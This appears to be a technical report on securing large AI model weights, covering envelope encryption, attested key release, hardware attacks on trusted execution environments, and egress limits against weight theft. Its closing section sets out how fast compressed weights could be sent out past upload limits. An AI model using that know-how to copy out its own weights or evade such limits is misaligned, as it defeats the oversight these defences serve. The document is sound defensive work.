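Companies usually keep important keys in a key service, which uses them on request but doesn't give them out. Such a service can't encrypt a model directly, because Google Cloud's accepts at most 64 KiB at a time and AWS's at most 4 KB. Envelope encryption solves this with two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which stays in the key service, encrypts the data key.

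Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives the general method. Write E(key, nonce, data) for encryption, where the nonce is a number used only once with each key. For model weights, the steps are:

1. The conversion machine generates a random 256-bit data key, D.
2. It splits the weights into chunks W₁ to Wₙ and encrypts each one: Cᵢ = E(D, Nᵢ, Wᵢ).
3. The key service encrypts D with the wrapping key K. The result is the wrapped key, D*. The conversion machine then deletes D.
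4. The company uploads the encrypted chunks and D* together.
5. A serving node downloads them and sends D* to the key service. If the node has permission, the service decrypts D* and returns D.
6. The node decrypts the chunks, loads the weights and deletes D.

AWS's *Generate data keys* describes a variant in which the service generates D and returns it with the wrapped copy. AWS doesn't store or track data keys after that, so the company's own software has to delete them.

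For a 1 TB model split into 2 MiB chunks, the pieces have these sizes:

| Item (illustration) | Size | Must it stay secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, 476,838 chunks | 1 TB | No |
| Integrity tags, 16 bytes per chunk | 7.6 MB | No |
| Wrapped data key, D* | Under 1 KB | No |
| Data key, D | 32 bytes | Yes |

### Why the file has to be in chunks

The usual cipher for weight files is AES-GCM. It turns the key, the nonce and a running counter into a stream of random-looking bytes, combines the stream with the data, and adds a tag that reveals any later change. The counter has 32 bits and goes up by one for every 16 bytes, so it runs out after about 64 GiB. The exact limit for one encryption is 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, according to Smith's (2017) correction in *RFC Errata* of an internet standard that was off by one byte. A 1 TB model must therefore be encrypted in at least 15 separate chunks.

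Each chunk also needs its own nonce. If two chunks share a key and a nonce, AES-GCM combines both with the same stream, so anyone who has both encrypted chunks can cancel it out and learn how the originals differ. Random nonces are safe for up to about four billion encryptions under one key, but numbering the chunks is simpler. Google's Tink library builds a 12-byte nonce from a 7-byte prefix for the file, a 4-byte chunk number and a final byte that marks the last chunk. Decryption therefore fails if an attacker swaps two chunks or cuts off the end of the file.

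CoreWeave's *Tensorizer*, a tool for loading models quickly, encrypts each chunk separately but doesn't protect against reordering or truncation. A company that uses it should also check the whole file's digest.

With numbered nonces, encrypting new data at the same position in the same file would reuse a nonce, so Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)* forbids it. A new version of the weights should therefore get a new data key.

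Encrypting a file in small chunks lets a node decrypt only the part that one GPU needs, but each chunk adds an authentication tag. AWS's encryption library uses 4 KB chunks by default, which would add 3.9 GB of tags to a 1 TB model.

### How long decryption takes

BoringSSL's *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM* reports that new code in Google's open-source cryptography library decrypts 16 KB messages at 10.1 GB per second on AMD's Zen 4 server chips and 14.2 GB per second on Intel's Emerald Rapids. Biggers wrote the code for the Linux kernel and measured its speed there on a single thread. If the BoringSSL figures are also for one thread, one core would take about 99 seconds to decrypt 1 TB on the AMD chip and 70 seconds on the Intel one. The older code would take nearly four minutes on the AMD chip.

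Eight cores decrypting chunks in parallel might get through 1 TB of weights in 12 seconds, though memory speed would make a real load somewhat slower. That adds little to the download, which takes most of an hour. Decryption time matters more when a node restarts a model from host memory, which takes about a second. To keep restarts that fast, the node has to hold the decrypted weights in memory.

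### Who can no longer read the model

The example fleet in the second section had 1,511 copies and 1,115 read paths. Suppose the company encrypts the weights on the conversion machine, allows only the model servers' accounts to unwrap the data key, and uses a loader that decrypts directly into memory. The last column shows what happens if it also encrypts the training checkpoint and its backup, and lets only the conversion job decrypt them.

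| Permission (illustration) | No file encryption | Encrypted after conversion | Checkpoint encrypted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the checkpoint store | 41 | 41 | 1 |
| Log in to the conversion machine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Download from the registries | 505 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore backups | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Read the build cache | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the shared filesystems | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Run as the model server | 500 | 500 | 500 |
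| Administer the serving fleet | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Administer the key service | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Read paths** | **1,115** | **563** | **519** |
| **People among them** | **84** | **62** | **18** |
| **Lasting plaintext copies** | **1,511** | **503** | **501** |

The fall in the total slightly overstates the benefit of encryption. Of the 505 registry permissions that stop mattering, 500 belong to serving nodes that also run a model server, so an intruder on one of those nodes can still get the weights. The number of people is a better measure, but it falls to 18 only if the 40 researchers can manage without the checkpoint, and many of them probably can't.

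Encryption also fixes several problems from earlier sections without any change to the software involved. Dragonfly's peers still don't check who is asking for a piece, but the piece is unreadable without the key. An old image layer in a registry, or a drive on its way to the manufacturer, holds only encrypted data. Encryption would also have protected the models in the open registries that Trend Micro found.

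The protection from encrypting the weight files depends on keeping permission to unwrap the key separate from permission to download the files. If the company gives both to the same groups, nobody loses access. If the company's cloud provider runs the key service, the provider may also still be able to read the weights.

### One data key or many

Google Cloud recommends generating a new data key every time a program writes data, and never using the same key for two users' data. Fine-tuned models belonging to different customers should therefore never share a data key. A company has more options for its own models. The table assumes ten 1 TB models, each served in three regions.

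| Each data key covers (illustration) | One leaked data key opens | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet | All ten models | Replacing it means encrypting 10 TB again |
| One region | All ten models, because every region has the same ones | Regions can't share encrypted files |
| One release of one model | That release | Ten keys to manage |
| One tensor (a block of weights) | That tensor | Hundreds of keys per model |

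One data key per release is the best choice for most fleets. Separate data keys for each region add almost no protection, because a thief needs only one region's copy. The company can instead wrap the same data key with a different wrapping key for each region. All regions then share one set of encrypted files, and the company can cut off a region by disabling its wrapping key. AWS also lets a company attach a label to a wrapped key, such as the region and release, and anyone unwrapping the key has to supply exactly the same label.

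Encrypting each tensor with its own key would limit a node to its share of the model, but only if the key service withheld the other keys. It can also add many requests. In one of the methods in Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS*, every decryption requires a call to the key service, so starting a model with 707 tensors on 500 nodes would take more than 350,000 calls.

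### What rotation and revocation can do

Rotation usually means replacing the wrapping key with a new version. AWS warns that this doesn't change the data keys or re-encrypt any data, so it doesn't help if a data key has leaked. AWS keeps the old versions so that old data can still be decrypted, and for that reason it advises against rotation unless a rule requires it. Google Cloud recommends rotating regularly and after any suspected incident. For model weights, AWS has the better argument, at least on routine rotation, because the same 32-byte data key decrypts the files before and after.

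To rewrap a data key, the company unwraps it, wraps it under a different wrapping key and disables the old wrapping key. No one can then unwrap copies of the data key that were wrapped under the old key. This is useful when too many people had permission to use the old wrapping key, and it changes only a few hundred bytes, whereas re-encrypting the weights would rewrite a terabyte. Anyone who had already obtained the data key can still use it to decrypt the weights.

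If the data key itself leaks, the company has to re-encrypt the weights with a new key and deliver the new files, which means moving 500 TB for 500 nodes. The leaked key still opens every old encrypted copy, so the company also has to find and delete those copies one by one, which would be unnecessary if the key had stayed secret.

A company can revoke access to the weights by disabling the wrapping key, but this doesn't immediately stop servers that are already running. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a virtual machine. The disk keeps working after the company disables the wrapping key because the machine's hardware already holds the data key. It fails only when someone detaches it and tries to attach it again. Similarly, a model server that has loaded its weights keeps running, possibly for months, but new or restarted servers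 can't load the model.

Permanently deleting the wrapping key is the best way to retire a model, because it makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups and layers. The company must first be certain that it no longer needs those copies, because it won't be able to read them either. An outage of the key service has a milder effect, preventing new nodes from starting until it ends.

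Neither rotation nor revocation can recall a plaintext copy. Someone who has copied the decrypted weights doesn't need a key.

### CryptoTensors, and what it costs to load

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a file format that puts envelope encryption inside the model file. It extends Safetensors, a widely used format in which the weights follow a header listing each tensor's name, shape and position. Each tensor is encrypted with its own random data key, and a master key encrypts the data keys. The header stores the encrypted keys, rules on who may load the model, and a digital signature that exposes tampering. This adds an average of a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor.

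The encrypted weights keep their positions in the file, so existing tools can still index it. This requires a readable header, so anyone with the file can see how the model is built. The threat model assumes an attacker who has the whole file but no key, and it does not cover the security of the key service.

Zhu and colleagues tested six open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They loaded each one with two common libraries, vLLM and Transformers, on a server with 512 GB of memory and an ordinary hard disk. The times are averages of 20 runs.

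| Model | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.3 s | 2.1 s | 1.2 s | 2.7 s |
| 8B | 1.7 s | 27.1 s | 4.6 s | 25.6 s |
| 14B | 3.1 s | 61.9 s | 9.6 s | 50.2 s |
| 32B | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |

The paper reports that encryption slowed model loading in vLLM by about 8 times on average, but its measurements give a range of 6 to 20 times. Encryption barely affected the model's speed after loading.

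These ratios probably exaggerate the slowdown in a real fleet. A hard disk can't read a 65 GB model in 7.6 seconds, so the plain files were almost certainly already in the server's memory. A node that fetches the model over a network would take much longer to load even the plain files. The time is still a problem, because at the speed of the 32B test, an encrypted 1 TB model would take about 28 minutes to load.

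Decryption accounts for only a small part of that time. In a profile of one tensor of about 300 MiB, it took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, or 13.5%. Copying the data and converting it for Python took nearly all the rest. A later version of the CryptoTensors library encrypts in 2 MiB chunks and can pass decrypted data to Python without the extra copy, which should remove part of the delay. The later version can also rewrap keys.

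In this design, the key service gives the master key to the loader, whereas in Google Cloud's scheme the wrapping key never leaves the service. If a company used one master key for all its models, a single compromised node could unlock every model file it could download, so each release needs its own master key. The format also lets a company save time by encrypting only some of the tensors. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, but they measured only the time and memory saved, not how useful the unencrypted tensors would be to a thief. Partial encryption is reasonable for a public model with a few changed layers, but a company that trained its model from scratch should encrypt everything.

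### Where plaintext comes back

The easiest way to lose the benefit of encryption is to decrypt the files onto the node's drive. Engineers may do this with a helper program when the model server can only read ordinary files. This leaves one plaintext copy on the drive and another in the page cache. Conversion jobs also write each GPU's share of the weights back to disk in plaintext unless they encrypt it first.

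If a loader decrypts the weights in memory, the page cache holds only the encrypted file. vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* describes loading encrypted weights from storage directly to the GPU. If the operating system decrypts them instead, as with the per-boot key for local drives, the cache holds plaintext.

Decrypting the weights in memory moves the risk to the server program's memory. CryptoTensors keeps decrypted tensors there for reuse, and in the profiled case the program briefly held the encrypted tensor and two decrypted copies. Linux can write a program's memory to disk, for example by moving some of it to swap space when memory runs short. Kubernetes nodes have traditionally run without swap, and administrators of other servers can turn it off or encrypt it.

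The other situation is a crash, after which Linux may save the program's memory to a file for debugging. By default, this file includes memory that the program filled itself but leaves out data that it mapped from a file on disk. A model server that maps plain weight files may therefore leave no weights in its crash file, while one that decrypts its weights leaves a plaintext copy and possibly the data key. NVIDIA's debugging tools can also save GPU memory after a crash if an engineer turns that on. A company that encrypts its weights should turn off crash files on serving nodes or treat them as copies of the model.

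Confidential computing covers some of these places. It encrypts the processor's memory, the data passing between processor and GPU and, on NVIDIA's Blackwell and later chips, the links between GPUs, according to Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services. The weights are still in plaintext in the GPU itself.

Some methods of speeding up scaling load the weights without using the wrapping key. A replica that copies weights from another replica's GPUs, as at Runway and H Company, gets them already decrypted and doesn't need to call the key service. Disabling the key therefore doesn't stop replicas from copying weights this way or starting from a memory snapshot.

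### If the GPU needs plaintext anyway

The weights end up in plaintext on every serving node, so encrypting the files gives no protection against an intruder who controls one.

But many ways into a fleet don't lead to a serving node. The open registries exposed stored models, and the SAP flaws gave Wiz's researchers access to shared folders. Encrypted model files in either place would have been useless to an intruder who couldn't unwrap the key. Encryption would not have prevented the Mistral leak, because the customer had to be able to run the model. Whether it would have helped at Fireworks depends on whether the stolen credentials could also unwrap keys, which isn't public. An attacker needs control of the machine or its hardware to take weights out of GPU memory, and far fewer people have that control than can read a bucket or a registry.

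A better objection is that encryption concentrates the risk in the data key. A thief who wants an unencrypted model has to move a terabyte, which takes time and may attract attention. If the encrypted files are easy to get, the thief needs only the 32-byte key, and no limit on data leaving the network would catch a transfer that small. So the company should keep its existing restrictions on the encrypted files and delete the data key from each node as soon as the weights have loaded. Decryption takes only a core-minute or two per start, which is still little compute for the risk that encryption removes.

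The weakest point is then the request for the key. The service in the steps above returns the data key to any program with the right credential, including an intruder's program using a stolen one. In NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers, the machine must prove what hardware and software it is running before it receives the key.

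## How can a key be released only to an approved server?

A key service that checks only identity sends the data key to anyone with an approved credential. The credential identifies the machine or program making the request but doesn't show what condition the machine is in. An intruder who takes over a genuine node therefore gets the key, which decrypts every encrypted copy of the model.

A company can also require remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs evidence of what the machine is running and another party checks it. The key service releases the key only if the evidence matches a list of approved hardware and software. An intruder who starts a different program on the machine, or changes the approved one before it starts, produces different evidence and gets no key.

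### From request to key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure for containers on Kubernetes. The procedure requires a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host cannot read it, and a GPU with a matching protected mode. It also relies on measurements, which are hashes of the software and settings that the hardware records as the machine starts.

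1. Before deployment, the model owner encrypts the weights, builds and signs the container image that will serve them, and writes the release policy. The measurements that an approved server should produce, called reference values, go to the verifier.
2. Kubernetes assigns a pod to a suitable node. Kata Containers, an open-source tool, starts the pod inside its own small confidential virtual machine.
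3. The virtual machine requests the model's key from the key broker, the service that controls release. It receives a nonce, a random number that is valid for this request only.
4. A program in the virtual machine collects evidence tied to the nonce. The processor signs the virtual machine's measurements, and the GPU signs a report on its own state.
5. The verifier checks the evidence against the reference values and the policy.
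6. If everything matches, the key broker sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
7. The model server decrypts the weights in protected memory and only then starts accepting requests.

The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing evidence recorded earlier from a healthy server. The verifier also rejects evidence that shows unexpected firmware or disabled security features. It may pass part of the evidence to the chip makers' checking services, according to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*.

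The host cannot forge a GPU's report because it lacks the signing key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) that NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and that only one security processor on the chip can use it.

The host carries the virtual machine's network traffic, so it could try to intercept the data key on its way in. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how to prevent this. The protected program generates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its evidence. The key service encrypts the data key with that public key, so only the protected program can decrypt it.

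Attested release also works with the delivery methods described earlier. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes weights distributed as an encrypted container image through an ordinary registry, which a server can decrypt only after attestation. Red Hat presents this as exploratory work, not a supported product.

### Who holds which secret

The design is meant to keep the people who run the servers from reading the model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties, four of which matter most for the weights.

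| Party | What it controls | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, serving code, container image, release policy | Administration of the customer's infrastructure |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier's policy, key service settings | Administration of the cluster or its nodes, by default |
| Platform operator | Cluster, nodes, firmware, network, storage | Unencrypted weights, model keys, contents of protected memory |
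| Customer who sends the requests | Its own data and users | Unencrypted weights, model keys |

Confidential computing keeps the model secret, but the platform operator can still stop the service by deleting the pod, blocking its network or refusing to give it a node.

NVIDIA's division of roles assumes separate organisations. A laboratory that serves its own model may fill every role except the customer's, so it has to separate those roles among its own teams. If the same administrators run the serving nodes and the key broker, they can approve a program of their own and have the key sent to it.

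In the illustrative fleet, encrypting the weights and the training checkpoint left 18 people who could read the model, ten of whom administered the serving fleet. Attested release removes those ten if they can't change the policy or the approved image, which leaves eight. But anyone who can get an image approved can also read the model. If 12 other engineers can do so without a second person's review, the total rises to 20, two more than before attested release.

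### Where the key service runs

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program is a general-purpose loader for the encrypted weights. It contains no secrets, because anyone with the image could extract them. The company should destroy the unencrypted originals, or train the model in a protected environment from the start.

The company also has to choose where to put the key service:

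| Place | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Often has built-in support for checking the evidence | Anyone who controls the company's cloud account, or the provider itself, can get around the policy |
| The company's own service on a separate machine | An intruder in the cloud account can't edit the policy | The company has to build it securely, check the evidence correctly and protect the connection |
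| A service inside the protected environment | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, and keys are difficult to preserve when the environment shuts down |

The first option is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder with an AWS administrator account could gain permission to decrypt by editing one policy. They read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the third option.

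AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that can communicate only with the rented machine that hosts them. AWS signs a document containing each enclave's measurements, and its key service can refuse to decrypt unless those measurements match the policy.

| | NVIDIA's design | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the evidence | The makers of the processor and GPU | AWS |
| What hides memory from the host | Encryption by the processor, access control in the GPU | AWS's own isolation of virtual machines |
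| Whom the model owner has to trust | The chip makers and the key-release authority | AWS |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes AWS's evidence as the simplest to check among the three largest clouds, but notes that Nitro does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. Ritual also found that demanding workloads ran much slower because the enclave connects through its host machine, which would be a problem when loading a terabyte of weights. AWS's approach suits a company that already trusts AWS and mainly fears stolen credentials or its own staff.

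### Policies that approve too much

Attested key release is only as strict as its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish flaws in the hardware and software a company buys from mistakes the company makes itself. They list many such mistakes, most of them unrelated to chips.

| Weak point | What could happen |
|---|---|
| A rule accepts requests from outside the protected environment | Whatever the rule admits can decrypt the model |
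| Too many people can edit the policy | One stolen account can approve itself |
| The policy accepts debug mode | An attacker can watch the program while it holds the weights |
| The policy still lists retired versions | An attacker can start an old version with a known flaw and receive the key |
| An intruder controls the build system | The approved image contains the intruder's code |
| A program inside has a bug in how it reads network replies | A hostile host can attack it from outside |
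| One key protects too many models | A single leak exposes all of them |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a thief may store the encrypted weights until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. They recommend detecting a tampered build by having different parties build the program from the same source and check that the results are identical. This requires a build process that gives the same output every time, which container image builds often don't.

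The evidence may also be incomplete. The Ritual engineer's essay describes BadAML, an attack that uses the configuration tables a host supplies to a virtual machine as it boots. The tables can contain code, which the guest's operating system runs with access to protected memory. If the tables aren't measured, the evidence looks normal despite the attack. According to the essay, Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so a customer has nothing reliable to compare them with.

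### Attacks on the hardware that signs the evidence

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys used to prove that it is genuine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the memory encryption in current Intel and AMD server processors.

The attack works because the encryption always turns the same data at the same memory location into the same scrambled result. An observer who records traffic to the memory modules can therefore recognise repeated values. The researchers needed access to the memory slots, control of the host's operating system and less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. Earlier estimates had put the cost of this kind of attack at around $170,000. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

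Chuang and colleagues obtained a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could use it to sign false evidence for any software. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU check with a genuine report from a different computer, while their own programs ran without protection.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says its technology is still not designed to resist such physical attacks, as it said about the earlier WireTap and Battering RAM attacks. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. AMD gave another research group the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack that also required access to the motherboard. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, so the weakness in those processors is permanent.

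For key release, the forged evidence matters more than the attack on one server's memory. If a key broker accepts any genuine Intel processor and checks nothing else, an attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to request the weights, so guards at the company's data centre would not prevent the theft.

Checking identity is therefore still useful. In the virtual machine edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the key broker checks both the requester's identity and the verifier's findings. Chuang and colleagues suggest also accepting only specific processors in places known to be secure. An attacker would then have to tamper with one of the company's own machines. A list of approved processors is easy to maintain for servers that a company owns, but much harder for a company that rents 100 different machines a week.

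A cloud provider could solve this by signing a statement that a processor is in its data centre. According to the essay, Azure's and AWS's evidence already shows this, but the evidence from Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines does not. Intel has published a standard way for operators to sign such statements, but the tools for doing so were not yet available at the time of the essay.

Some attacks need no physical access, such as Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware reported on in April 2026. It exploits flaws in how AMD's server processors route memory traffic during boot. A malicious host could use it to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its evidence, and the researchers succeeded every time. Fixing such flaws usually requires new firmware, so a release policy should set a minimum firmware version and raise it when a fix comes out.

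### The weights inside the GPU

Even a confidential GPU holds the weights in plaintext and relies on access control to protect them. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the memory inside, which would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

The researchers also found NVIDIA's system hard to judge from outside, because most of its software is closed and the company's public descriptions leave out many details. They tested only a single H100, an older GPU, because their test system didn't support the protected mode across several GPUs. The virtual machine has full control over its GPU, so an intruder who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

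CloakLM, the system from Jain and colleagues, instead hides the layout of the weights. Inference software normally loads a model's layers in order and places each in one continuous stretch of memory, which makes the weights easy to reassemble from a raw copy of the memory. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the 2 MB pages that hold them, and can reshuffle those pages while the model runs. It also fills the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

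Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, they copied GPU memory with a published technique and tried to reassemble the model. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. In another experiment, they simulated a tap on the link to the GPU. Shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of a small stolen classifier from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

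Reshuffling takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the researchers saw no effect on speed when they did it once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. The decoy traffic adds more time to loading, 9 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds for the largest. The paper reports a rate of 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but its measurements fit 1.1 seconds per billion parameters better. For a 1 TB model with 16-bit weights, the delay would be about 18 minutes at the first rate and 9 minutes at the second.

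The test shows that CloakLM defeats two existing attacks, but not how well it would resist an attacker who knows about it. Every page still contains real weights, so if the model was fine-tuned from a public one, a thief could probably match each page to the public original and restore the order. Jain and colleagues aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

| Who is trying to read the weights | Confidential GPU | CloakLM |
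|---|---|---|
| An administrator of the host | Blocks access | No protection, because it trusts the host |
| Someone tapping the link to the GPU | Encrypts the traffic | Scrambles the order and adds noise |
| Someone reading the GPU's memory chips directly | Outside its threat model | Scrambles the layout |
| An intruder inside the inference software | No protection | No protection |

Adding CloakLM to confidential GPUs would give a company a little more protection, mostly against physical probing. A company without confidential GPUs gets some protection from CloakLM by changing only its software.

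### What protection costs in speed

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each test on the same machine, once with protection on and once with it off.

| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, software adapted for confidential mode | Under 1% |
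| A model with 229 billion parameters on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, very short answers | About 14% |
| One GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

Standard software is slow in confidential mode because the GPU must wait while the processor fetches each new token from it. Normally the GPU keeps working during the transfer. NVIDIA's patches move the transfer into the background. With several GPUs, the remaining slowdown comes mainly from encrypting the traffic between them, which reduces the speed of those links by 10 to 18%.

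Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from a low figure, but they publish the bad results along with the good ones. If a company is willing to adapt its software, speed is no longer a strong argument against serving models on confidential GPUs.

Protection does slow the loading of weights. In one test, data moved from the processor to a GPU at 3.5 GB per second with protection and 51.6 GB per second without it. Another test reached about 10 GB per second with protection. If a node divides a 1 TB model equally among eight GPUs that load in parallel, the transfer would take between 12 and 36 seconds instead of about 2.4. As with decryption, this mainly slows fast restarts from host memory.

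Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or how much slower a confidential virtual machine starts. They also left out transfers between servers, which they expect to be harder in confidential mode. Some fleets copy weights this way, from one node's GPUs to another's, and these copies also bypass the key service. Jain and colleagues point out that the hardware doesn't protect ordinary network links between racks, so the company would have to encrypt that traffic itself and make each receiving node pass attestation.

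### If the key broker is down

As with any key service, an outage of the key broker stops new servers from starting but does not stop those already running. Attestation adds more points of failure, because an outage of the verifier, or of an outside checking service it relies on, has the same effect.

The effect of a broker outage depends on how many servers have to start during it. The illustrative fleet replaces 100 nodes a week, so a four-hour outage would delay two or three replacements, which users probably wouldn't notice. If demand rose during the outage and the fleet needed 150 more nodes, all 150 would sit idle. The worst case is a power failure that restarts a whole region while the broker is also down, which is likely if the broker runs in the same building. The company should therefore run brokers in more than one region and keep them off the clusters that depend on them.

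During a long outage, engineers may be tempted to skip the check that a server is approved, or to keep a spare copy of the key somewhere convenient. Either shortcut creates a way to read the weights that the design is meant to prevent, and an attacker could cause an outage to get engineers to take one.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially dangerous models and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. Someone with a stolen credential would then usually be unable to reach the service. This could work for a fixed fleet of servers that restarts on a schedule, but a fleet that scales automatically needs keys at any hour, so the service would be online most of the time.

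### A flaw in the approved software

Some inference providers now sell private inference, in which attestation shows customers what code will handle their prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing it too. In November 2026, an intruder got into one private inference provider through the software that the attestation covers.

The provider NEAR AI runs open models in confidential virtual machines. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the inference engine on NEAR AI's servers, to run code on one of them. From there the intruder reached other systems and took account details of about 100 users, along with chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system without confidential computing. On 8 November, the intruder could also have watched requests as the compromised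 server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

The hardware kept the host out, as its makers promise, but the intruder was running code inside the protected environment. Attestation measures software as it loads, and the server had loaded exactly the software NEAR AI intended, so the evidence from a compromised SGLang server would look the same as from a healthy one.

NEAR AI's report does not mention weights, and an intruder would have little reason to steal an open model. The same flaw would probably have exposed a secret model's weights. An inference engine has to read the weights and the requests, so an intruder who can run code inside the engine can generally read both. The intruder could also have taken the data key if the engine hadn't deleted it.

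The approved program is also the part of the fleet that strangers can reach most easily, because it accepts input from them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping as little third-party code in it as possible, but inference engines are large and change often. A company could put the code that receives and interprets requests in one protected virtual machine and the weights in another, with a narrow connection between them. An intruder who broke into the first machine would then need a second flaw to reach the weights.

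NEAR AI installed a fix on all its inference servers, replaced its credentials and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. A company that uses attested release also has to remove the flawed image from the approved list. Otherwise anyone who controls a host can start the old version, receive the key with valid evidence and then use the flaw to break in.

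## Can a copy be noticed or stopped on its way out?

Someone who can read the weights on a serving node still has to move a very large file to a machine they control. A company can limit how fast data leaves, watch for signs that a copy is leaving, or check afterwards for unplanned copies.

### How long a terabyte takes

Transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection's speed. The table is for a model with 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, which is 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Sending that out takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

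| What the thief sends (illustration) | At 100 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file, 1 TB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| A 4-bit version, 250 GB | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| A 1.15-bit version, 72 GB | 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 6.7 days |
| The whole file, split across 500 nodes that each send at this speed | 0.2 seconds | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours |

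*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 1.15-bit figure. A thief can compress a model much further than a company that has to serve it could, because the thief can repair the damage by training it further. The researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it further on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

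The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. A model with 7 billion parameters lost far more at 1.5 bits, dropping from 70.5% to 48.5%, but it got only a twentieth of the repair training. The paper also suggests that larger models could be compressed 100-fold, but doesn't test how well they would then work. A model already stored at 4 bits can't be shrunk by as much.

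The last row shows why a limit on each node is not enough. A thief who controls the whole fleet can send a different piece of the weights from every node, so the company has to cap the total leaving the fleet.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Egress is network traffic that leaves a protected environment, and an egress limit caps its rate. Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024). He estimated about a 60% chance that compressing a model's answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defence, even without strong guarantees.

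The limit on outbound traffic belongs at a point that all traffic leaving the serving nodes has to cross, on equipment that the nodes' administrators can't reconfigure. An intruder with full control of a node can switch off any limit the node enforces on itself.

Text needs very little bandwidth. Brown and colleagues estimate that ten pages of text a day comes to about 30 KB per person. One generated image adds 1.5 MB, half an hour of speech 29 MB, and half an hour of video 1.1 GB. A million text users therefore need about 30 GB a day, an average of less than 3 megabits per second, while a million video users would need more than 1,000 TB a day. The researchers suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from those that assemble images or sound, so that only the model's own output has to leave the guarded machines.

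*Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, roughly the size of a leading model, so a thief who took over the whole connection could copy the weights out in about a day. One commenter objected that users would notice if every answer failed for 24 hours, and Rinberg agreed. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the capacity between normal traffic and the limit. If the company with a million text users set its limit at twice its normal traffic, the spare 30 GB a day would carry the full 1 TB in 33 days, or the 72 GB version in less than three.

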